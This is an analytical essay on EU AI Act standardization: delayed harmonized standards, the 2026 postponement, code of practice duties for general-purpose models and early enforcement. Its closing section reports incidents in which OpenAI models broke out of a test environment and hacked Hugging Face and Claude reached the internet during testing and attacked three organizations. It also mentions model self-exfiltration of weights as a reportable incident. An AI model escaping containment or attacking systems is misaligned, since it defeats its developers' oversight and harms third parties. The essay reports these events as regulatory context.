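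The presumption on data has limited value because the evidence it requires is nearly the same as what Article 10(4) requires anyway. If the hiring company sold its software to Portuguese hospitals, it would have to show that its data reflects job applications to those hospitals. It would still have to prove that the data meets the rest of Article 10, including the rules on bias.

The cybersecurity presumptions could save more work. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, applies to most software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to design their products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and issue a declaration of conformity. For a high-risk AI system, the declaration must also show that the system has the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The main risk of this route is that a general security test may not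 be enough, because Article 15 mentions attacks specific to AI, such as slipping corrupted examples into the training data. The route also does not cover accuracy or robustness.

The Cyber Resilience Act also does not cover every product. Software that employers install on their own computers would normally fall under it, but a hiring tool offered only as an online service may not. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems start to apply.

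This route may still involve harmonized standards, since a manufacturer can use them to gain a presumption of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act. The first European standard supporting that law came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. As with EN 18286, publication alone does not create a presumption.

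### Voluntary in law, compulsory in practice?

Critics often argue that firms have no real choice but to follow harmonized standards, whatever the law says, partly because of cost. Without a cited standard, the provider has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance, which Smith calls more complex and costly. The hiring company with 80 employees cannot spread the cost of lawyers and test engineers over many products, as a large company can.

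According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), legislators deliberately kept the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems abstract, which makes them hard to implement without standards. The requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, for example, is probably less precise than the Council wanted essential requirements to be in 1985.

Notified bodies may add to the pressure to use standards. Autischer and colleagues argue that without standards, certification bodies lack objective criteria for evaluating a system. A cautious assessor may therefore prefer a published standard to a company's own method, and may charge more to examine such a method. This is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how notified bodies treat companies' own methods under the AI Act. The Act's rule on notified bodies for biometric systems is a stronger reason to use standards, and the 2026 amendments confirm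 a similar rule for some regulated products that contain high-risk AI.

Buyers can also make a standard hard to avoid, as happened in *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012). Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. DVGW, a private German association, had certified the fittings but cancelled the certificate when Fra.bo did not supply a positive result from a new 3,000-hour test. German law presumed that certified fittings met the national requirements, and only DVGW could certify them. In theory, Fra.bo could have sold its fittings without a certificate and proved their quality with an expert report. The Court of Justice took account of evidence that this option was of little or no practical use, because such reports had no specific procedure and cost extra. Almost all German customers bought only certified fittings. The Court concluded that DVGW in reality controlled access to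 the German market, so the EU's rules on the free movement of goods applied to it even though it was private.

*Fra.bo* concerned a national certificate, not a harmonized standard, and the Court did not declare DVGW's rules legally binding. But the Court relied on *Fra.bo* in its 2024 ruling on Public.Resource.Org, when it observed that administrative difficulties and additional costs may make it hard or even impossible for firms to use a route other than a harmonized standard. It also noted that one of the four standards in that case was plainly mandatory. EU chemicals law names CEN's standards as the test method for nickel release, so a manufacturer cannot choose another. The AI Act has no comparable rule.

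Defenders of the system reply that firms do use other routes. Manufacturers that cannot rely on a cited standard can still sell their products after an assessment by a notified body, and new products often reach the market before anyone has written a standard for them. Public buyers also have less freedom than the customers in *Fra.bo*. Under EU procurement law, a city that asks for software made to a particular standard must normally accept any solution that the bidder can prove is equivalent. A private employer has no such duty and can insist on EN 18286 in its contracts.

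Nobody seems to have published figures on how often firms choose another route, though such figures would help to settle the argument. A Commission proposal reproduced by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, puts the number of harmonized standards at more than 3,600. This indicates how much the single market relies on standards, but not how many firms do without them. The best evidence is in firms' technical files, which are not public. The AI Act may eventually provide better data. Providers of most high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring must upload their declaration of conformity to an EU database, and the declaration must name any harmonized standards used. Once these duties apply, researchers could count how many declarations in the public part of the database name none.

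The legislators' actions suggest that, for now, companies have limited choice between harmonized standards and their own solutions. In July 2026, the legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because standards and other guidance were late, and warned that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs. If companies could easily rely on their own solutions, late standards would have been a weaker reason for delay.

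The pressure to follow a harmonized standard varies between providers, however. The hiring company can assess its own system whether or not it follows one, so it can choose not to, though that is expensive. A small provider of emotion recognition software would need a notified body if it didn't follow the standard, and may be unable to afford one.

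## Why the AI Act's standards were late and what followed

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver standards on all ten topics in the Commission's request by April 2025. As of early December 2026, they appear to have finished only EN 18286, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, by 16 months for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and by a year for those in regulated products.

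### From the first request to the first citation

The European Commission began preparing the standards long before the AI Act was law. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) dates from 5 December 2022 and invited comments until 3 January 2023. The final version of the request set the first deadline in April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. A presentation by the secretariat of JTC 21, which national governments received as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives the same date. Later accounts often get this deadline wrong. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* gave it as August 2025, which was the deadline in the second request.

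| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts the first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes, and CEN and CENELEC expect to continue into 2026 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission adopts the second request |
| 31 August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
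| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| Late October 2025 | The first public enquiry opens, on EN 18286 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to link the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force and postpones the high-risk rules |
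| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 appears in the Official Journal |

In the second request, the European Commission said that the subject was technically complex and novel and that the drafters needed a new deadline, but it gave them only ten weeks. CEN and CENELEC had said in April that the work would extend into 2026, so the new date was unrealistic. The Commission had drafted the request in January 2025, and the date may have been chosen then and left unchanged during five months of consultation.

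By September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so providers would have had little or no time to work with a standard before they needed it. (The secretariat's slides give August 2026 as the deadline in the second request, but the decision itself says 31 August 2025.)

### Where the requested standards stand

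On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament's researchers found that every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. That still appears to be true in early December. The table combines the drafts listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, with the progress reported in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025).

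| Topic | Document | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft finished in December 2025; German edition dated June 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft due by early 2026 |
| Bias in datasets and systems | prEN 18283 | Working draft due by early 2026 |
| Logs | prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry on the ISO/IEC text due to close on 10 February 2026 |
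| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for January 2026, in a joint draft with logs and human oversight |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Same joint draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | Previously prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Full rewrite under way in December 2025 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |

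JTC 21 reorganized some of this work in the first half of 2026. Logs, transparency and human oversight used to share one draft, and each now has its own. The transparency draft now has the number previously used for accuracy and robustness. Those two topics do not appear among the major projects in the Luxembourg list either, so they have probably moved to later parts of the same series.

The risk management standard seems to be the furthest advanced of the unfinished standards, but its status is unclear. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalog entry from the German standards body, lists a draft edition of June 2026 as withdrawn. This may only mean that the comment period has ended, since the Luxembourg list still had the project under development in July. If the German edition marks the start of the public enquiry, the enquiry began about six months after the draft was completed. The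 Commission had promised to check every requested standard before its enquiry, which could explain part of the delay.

EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry before the end of December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the rules for hiring systems start to apply. Providers would then receive the standard on the day they needed to have finished applying it. Drafts still with a working group will probably come too late for this first date unless the later stages go faster.

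The second request also expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission will have to extend it or issue another if it wants the remaining drafts to qualify as harmonized standards. It extended the expiry date once before, when it replaced the first request.

### How other product laws compare

The AI standards were late mainly because their deadline was ambitious. The average harmonized standard took six years, according to the Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, but the first AI request allowed 23 months for all the standards it covered. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 less than 38 months after that request, and its citation followed three months later, so the first AI standard took less time than average. If the others took six years from May 2023, they would arrive in May 2029, after both of the new dates for the high-risk rules.

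The Commission waited until the Cyber Resilience Act was final before requesting standards for it. The law dates from 23 October 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) followed about three months later. The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, some 21 months after the request and 25 months after the law. For the AI Act, EN 18286 came out exactly two years after the law was published. This compares only one standard from each law, and cybersecurity experts had more existing standards to build on, but it suggests that the AI drafters gained very little from starting 14 months before they had a final text.

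Standards for other EU laws have also been delayed. Smith gives radio equipment as one of the clearest examples, because nearly all manufacturers of affected products had to plan for assessment by a notified body until the Commission cited the EN 18031 standards. Harmonized standards for the EU's medical device regulations were also late, and the sector used "state-of-the-art" standards in the meantime. The revision of EN 197-1, a standard for cement, has taken more than a decade.

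Engineers have understood cement for a long time. If its standard can still take ten years to revise, some of the delay in JTC 21 must come from the way Europe makes standards, and not only from the novelty of AI.

### What slowed the drafters

A common explanation for the delay is that the drafters started before they knew what the law would require. This helps to explain why little was ready in 2024, but much less about the delay in 2026. Almost 14 of the 23 months in the first request had passed when the AI Act was published, and until then drafters could not be sure of the definitions or the exact wording of each requirement. However, the European Commission kept the same topics in the second request and wrote that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same. The drafters therefore had to adapt their texts to the final Act, but did not have to start again.

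Immature test methods probably mattered more. Bisconti and Galisai observe that standardization needs stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that AI often lacks them. Small changes in the data can cause a large drop in a model's performance, and models can score well on many benchmarks by relying on superficial patterns. Suppose a laboratory runs a hiring system twice on the same 1,000 applications and gets two slightly different rankings. Bisconti and Galisai would have the laboratory vary the conditions in a controlled way and measure whether important properties, such as the error rate, remain stable, rather than require identical rankings. The drafters would still have to agree on how much variation is acceptable.

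Two other features of AI make the standards harder to draft. Providers often train their systems on data that someone else collected. A standard has to cover that data to be useful, but requiring providers to have complete control over it would block legitimate products. Providers also update their systems after release. A full evaluation after every update could be too expensive, so the standard has to define which changes require one.

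The order in which the drafts have progressed partly supports this explanation. The first finished standard covers how a company organizes its work, which requires no agreed test of a model. The drafts on datasets, bias and cybersecurity were among the least advanced in December 2025. But the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment are also late, even though they are largely about procedures. The committee had to relaunch the editorial team for conformity assessment in late 2025.

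The Commission's reviews show that poor drafting also delayed the standards. In February 2025 the Commission found the drafts imprecise, and later that year it reviewed the cybersecurity draft and again found that improvements were needed. The drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, two and a half years after the first request. The imprecision may partly result from the other problems, because experts who have no reliable test or cannot agree on a limit can most easily accept text that leaves the matter open.

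Disagreement was common. In late 2025 the working group on risk management was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to ETUC. It was still clarifying which organizations the standard applied to, and had already set aside work on a catalog of risks to save time. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which makes its standards more legitimate but gives more people a chance to object.

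At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 registered participants from 22 European countries attended the meeting, so the committee probably lacked the right skills and enough time rather than people. The JTC 21 secretariat had reported in September that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. A specialist in measuring bias, for example, may never have written a requirement that an inspector can check. In December, the dataset project was still asking for more contributions.

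Each organization's account also tends to suit its own interests. The Commission stressed the lack of experts, who are the standards bodies' responsibility. The secretariat stressed complexity and the need for consensus, which would have slowed anyone. Both accounts can be true, because a complex subject needs more experienced drafters and gives them more disagreements to settle. There are no published figures for how many months each cause added. The evidence is strongest for an unrealistic deadline, immature test methods and too few experienced drafters. The early start was probably a smaller problem.

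### Why the EU chose fixed dates

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Even without this support, the rules would have applied from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The link dealt directly with the problem of late standards, but companies would not have known in advance whether the rules would start before those dates. The link would also have given any company that wanted to delay the rules a reason to prolong the discussions in JTC 21 until then.

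The European Parliament and the Council dropped the link and turned the two latest dates into fixed starting dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. In the recitals, which explain a law but create no duties of their own, they told the Commission to ensure that support is available in time (Official Journal of the European Union). The amendments entered into force six days before the original date of 2 August 2026.

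Legislators justified the postponement mainly by arguing that missing standards and guidance had made compliance more costly than expected. No cited standard would have existed on 2 August 2026, and EN 18286 had been on sale for little more than a week. The lack of standards would have affected providers of biometric systems most, because they need a notified body when no standards are available. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks welcomed the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were interacting with a chatbot.

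Late standards were only part of the reason for delaying the Act's application. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Act can legally apply without standards, because companies can show compliance in other ways. Caroli considers enforcement a more substantial factor, because the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it and many member states had not yet set up the necessary structures. The legislators mentioned both factors, along with delays in arranging for outside bodies to assess products.

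The case against postponement is that it delays protection for people. For example, a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the Act originally promised for that time. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a group of European organizations argues that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards, instead of reopening it before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply.

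Some of these effects will outlast the postponement because systems already on the market are exempt. According to the amendments, a provider that has sold even one unit of a type and model before the date can keep selling other units without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years outside the high-risk rules. Frequent updates may limit this advantage, since a significant change ends the exemption.

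The postponement is also broader than the late standards required. It covers provider duties that hardly depend on a technical standard, such as keeping documents for ten years and correcting a system that does not comply. Legislators could have applied those duties earlier, but companies would then have faced several starting dates for one product.

In September 2026 the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticized the amendments from the opposite side, arguing in the Verfassungsblog article *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that new dates do not fix its design faults. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it when the new date arrives. Raposo also doubts that one standard can work for healthcare, law enforcement and education. She adds that uncertainty favors companies with enough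 lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

Six weeks later the Commission cited EN 18286, so the extra time produced at least one result. The extra time also gave the drafters a chance to test their methods, which they would not have had if the rules had applied in August. But Raposo's main point about missing standards still holds for nine of the ten topics. Her criticism of general standards is harder to answer with more time, because JTC 21 would have to finish those standards before adding versions for particular sectors.

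### Attempts to speed up the work

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the most delayed drafts. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Drafts that passed the enquiry could also skip the national bodies' formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

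Skipping the vote saves time partly by postponing improvements. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start work on immediately after the first was published. Suppose a trade union points out that a standard on human oversight gives recruiters too little time to overrule a ranking. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the weak clause could stay in the first edition, and providers might design their products around it and then have to adapt when the second edition came out. The Commission could still refuse to cite the first edition or restrict its citation, but that would use up some of the time saved.

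CMS reported that several members of the technical committee feared the measures would undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A small drafting group also makes it harder for organizations with little money to influence the text before the working groups see it. CEN and CENELEC replied that every draft would still go through a public enquiry. The enquiry protects the right to comment, but comments have less influence when the drafters can leave them for the next edition.

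The results so far are modest. As of early December 2026, only EN 18286 is available, and the small group probably contributed little to it, since its draft was ready for enquiry within weeks of the decision. The other drafts might be further behind without the measures, but there is no way to check. The measures also did nothing to create the missing test methods.

The Commission's decision to assess drafts before their enquiry may prove more useful. If the cybersecurity draft had reached citation with its faults uncorrected, CEN and CENELEC might have had to repeat the enquiry. Early assessment can still cause delay if too few officials are available to do it. JTC 21 has also been writing a technical report on how the standards fit together, so that companies can start preparing before the texts are final. The report will not give a presumption of conformity, and it was still unfinished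 in July 2026.

The Commission could have bypassed the standards bodies by writing common specifications itself. But in October 2025, its officials told members of the European Parliament that they had neither the time nor the resources to do so, according to *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission would have needed the same scarce experts as JTC 21 and faced the same gaps in test methods.

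This is also a reason to be cautious about the Commission's plan to add common specifications to more New Legislative Framework laws. Common specifications are more likely to help where a good technical solution already exists and the standards bodies are slow to adopt it.

Some of the tools in the Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 would have done little for the AI standards. Clearer deadlines, for example, would not have helped much, since JTC 21 missed two that were already clear. Specifications from other organizations help only if they suit the law, and the Commission had already found the most obvious international candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for quality management.

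The proposed interim documents look more promising. JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025, two years before the rules for hiring systems apply. If providers could have used an approved interim version as evidence, they could have begun adapting their products at once. But the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, and it is unlikely to become law in time to help with the first AI standards.

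The 2026 amendments have added to the drafters' workload. The Commission must also ask the standards bodies for joint documents for companies subject to both the AI Act and another product law. These documents should build on standards cited under both laws, so a joint document for a lift with an AI safety component depends on AI standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish.

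## What the AI Act provides for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act also allows harmonized standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. No such standard exists yet, and nobody appears to be writing one at the Commission's request. Most large model providers instead rely on a code of practice, which has a weaker legal effect. The AI Office has been able to enforce providers' duties since August 2026.

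### A presumption with no standard to support it

Article 40(1) covers general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk systems. A model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, as far as the standard covers them. Those sections (Articles 53 to 55) set out the main duties of model providers. A standard on how a model developer organizes its risk management could therefore give a presumption of conformity without the doubts about EN 18286 and Article 17.

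The standards now in preparation cannot give providers of general-purpose AI models a presumption of conformity with their duties under Articles 53 and 55. In its second request to CEN and CENELEC, M/613, the European Commission gave the free movement of high-risk AI systems as the reason for the work, and all ten topics concern such systems or their providers. EN 18286 is also written for providers of high-risk systems, though a company that trains a language model might find its procedures useful.

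*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little human involvement, falls under two sets of rules if it uses another company's model. Chapter V applies to the model and its provider, and Chapter III applies to the agent and its provider if the agent is high-risk. The same division applies to the company with 80 employees if its hiring software uses a supplier's language model. Standards may one day cover every requirement on the company's own software while none exist for the supplier's model.

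Under Article 40(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must issue standardization requests "without undue delay" for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the obligations of model providers. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued or announced any request covering model providers' obligations. The Commission chose to test the code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Joint standards, which legislators added to Article 40(2) in July 2026, also concern high-risk systems.

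The Act's wording favors an earlier request for a standard, since the Act has been in force for more than two years and treats the code of practice as a substitute only until a standard exists. The Commission could argue that the words "as applicable" let it wait while the code works. It also has a good practical reason for caution, because it requested the standards for high-risk systems early and most of them are still unfinished.

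### The duties a standard would cover

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognize when authors have reserved their rights. Finally, they must publish a summary of the training content.

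Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must also notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model.

The first obligation is to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Since no harmonized standard exists, each provider has to decide which protocols count as standardized. One provider might use a published test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, while another might choose a different test whose results can't be compared with the first.

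The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so a developer cannot wait for customers to report problems.

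The provider must document any serious incident and report it without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must include possible corrective measures. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days for models.

Finally, the provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes, for its physical infrastructure. The most obvious danger is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. "Adequate" could mean protection against a careless employee, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and the cost would differ greatly between them.

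### What the code of practice adds

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover these duties. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them, with support from academics, civil society and other companies. Independent experts wrote the current code after several rounds of comments, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers those in Article 55.

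Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which are almost identical, link harmonized standards to the obligations of model providers. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is published. A provider that complies with a harmonized standard gains a presumption of conformity for the obligations that the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

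Providers may rely on the code of practice until a harmonized standard is "published". Legislators probably meant cited in the Official Journal, but the articles do not say so. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 about three months before the Commission cited it. If the same happened with a standard for general-purpose AI models, a literal reading would end the right to rely on the code before the presumption of conformity began.

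The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks.

For each risk, the company defines tiers and decides in advance which are acceptable. Its highest tier for cyber offense might cover models that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. The company then tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. Outside evaluators must normally take part, but the chapter allows exceptions, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

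If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold back its release, and then assess the risk again. It must also set a security goal that states which attackers its protections should withstand. When it releases the model, it gives the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

The chapter also sets deadlines for the duty to report incidents. An initial report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

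The chapter is far more specific than Article 55, but it leaves the most important choice, how to define the risk tiers, to each company. Two signatories could therefore follow every step and still accept different levels of risk.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Shortly before enforcement began, the Commission said that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it.

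A company that has not signed the code has the same legal duties as one that has. It may choose its own methods, but it has to show the Commission how it meets those duties. For example, if Meta, which has not signed, relied only on its own staff to test a model with systemic risk, it would have to explain why those tests were adequate. It could not defend them by saying that only the code calls for outside evaluation. xAI also has to show how it meets its duties on documentation and copyright policy, because it did not sign the code's chapters on those subjects.

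In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information, since the AI Office would know less about how they work. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a similar expectation that providers should have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way".

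That goes further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55 by other means, not to comply with the code. Non-signatories may therefore find that their own methods are judged against the code, much as critics fear with harmonized standards. Signing also has a financial advantage, because the Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

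### Why relying on the code is weaker than a presumption

Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity in the EU. Regulation 2026/1744 removed that power. According to recital 41, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval was not strictly necessary. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view on whether the code is adequate. It must take the utmost account of the AI Board's opinion. The Board represents the member states.

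Recital 41 refers to Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the provisions that let providers rely on codes, but the second reference appears to be a mistake. Article 54 deals with the representatives that companies outside the EU must appoint, and its second paragraph only requires a company to enable its representative to do the job. The correct reference is almost certainly Article 55(2), which gives providers of models with systemic risk the right to rely on a code. The mistake should not harm anyone, since a recital creates no rules and Article 55(2) applies regardless.

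The amendments also left Articles 53(4) and 55(2) referring to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one by implementing act. The sensible reading is that a code counts as approved if the Commission has found it adequate, as it did with the present code in August 2025.

The table compares the code with harmonised standards and common specifications, which, unlike the code, would give model providers a presumption of conformity. The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards" in its online answers to questions about standards, but this is right only as a comparison with codes.

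| | Code of practice | Harmonized standard | Common specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Independent experts, with providers and other interested groups, organized by the AI Office | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | The Commission |
| Approval | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate, after the AI Board's opinion | National standards bodies adopt it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it | The Commission adopts it after a committee of member states gives an opinion |
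| Legal effect for model providers | They may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Presumption of conformity once cited | Presumption of conformity once it applies |
| Updating | The AI Office facilitates a review, and the Commission assesses the result | New edition and new citation | New implementing act, with repeal of any part that a cited standard replaces |
| Burden on those who depart from it | Show other adequate means of compliance | Show other adequate means of compliance | Justify a solution that is at least equivalent |

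Suppose a signatory follows the code fully, but the AI Office thinks the company's tests for cyber offense were too weak. The AI Office can ask the company to prove that the tests meet Article 55. If the company had instead followed a harmonized standard cited in the Official Journal, the AI Office would have to show why the tests did not meet Article 55 despite the standard.

The gap may be narrower in practice. The Commission has exclusive power to supervise model providers, whereas authorities in 27 member states share the supervision of most high-risk systems. A presumption is especially useful when a company could otherwise get a different answer in each country. A model provider deals only with the Commission, which has already declared the code adequate and would find it awkward to fine a company for doing exactly what the code prescribes.

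The code gives less protection in court than a harmonized standard does. A judge does not have to accept the Commission's view that the code is adequate. The Commission can also change that view more easily than it can withdraw the citation of a standard, because member states can block the withdrawal.

### No conformity assessment before release

A general-purpose model does not undergo a conformity assessment. A signatory of the Code of Practice sends the AI Office its report on a model with systemic risk, but does not need permission to release the model. If the provider also sells a high-risk system based on the model, that system does have to undergo a conformity assessment.

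A presumption of conformity is less valuable to model providers than to companies that sell face recognition software. Those companies can avoid assessment by a notified body if they apply cited standards that cover all the requirements in Section 2. Model providers do not need a notified body's assessment, so they would benefit from a presumption only if the AI Office questioned their compliance.

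The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties, and the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still prefers to start with these dialogues. If a dialogue is not enough, the Commission can now request documents, demand access to a model to run its own tests, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.

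Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts support the unit. The July amendments require adequate resources for the AI Office but leave the amount to the EU budget. Employees of model developers can report violations through a secure channel, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

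### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement began after two serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both could be true if the notification was confidential or came later.

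On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

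The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

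In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which describes Euronews' reporting.

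*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission said on 6 December that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall so far.

The legal basis for a case is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Since both incidents happened during tests, the companies could argue that the duties in Article 55 did not yet apply to the models.

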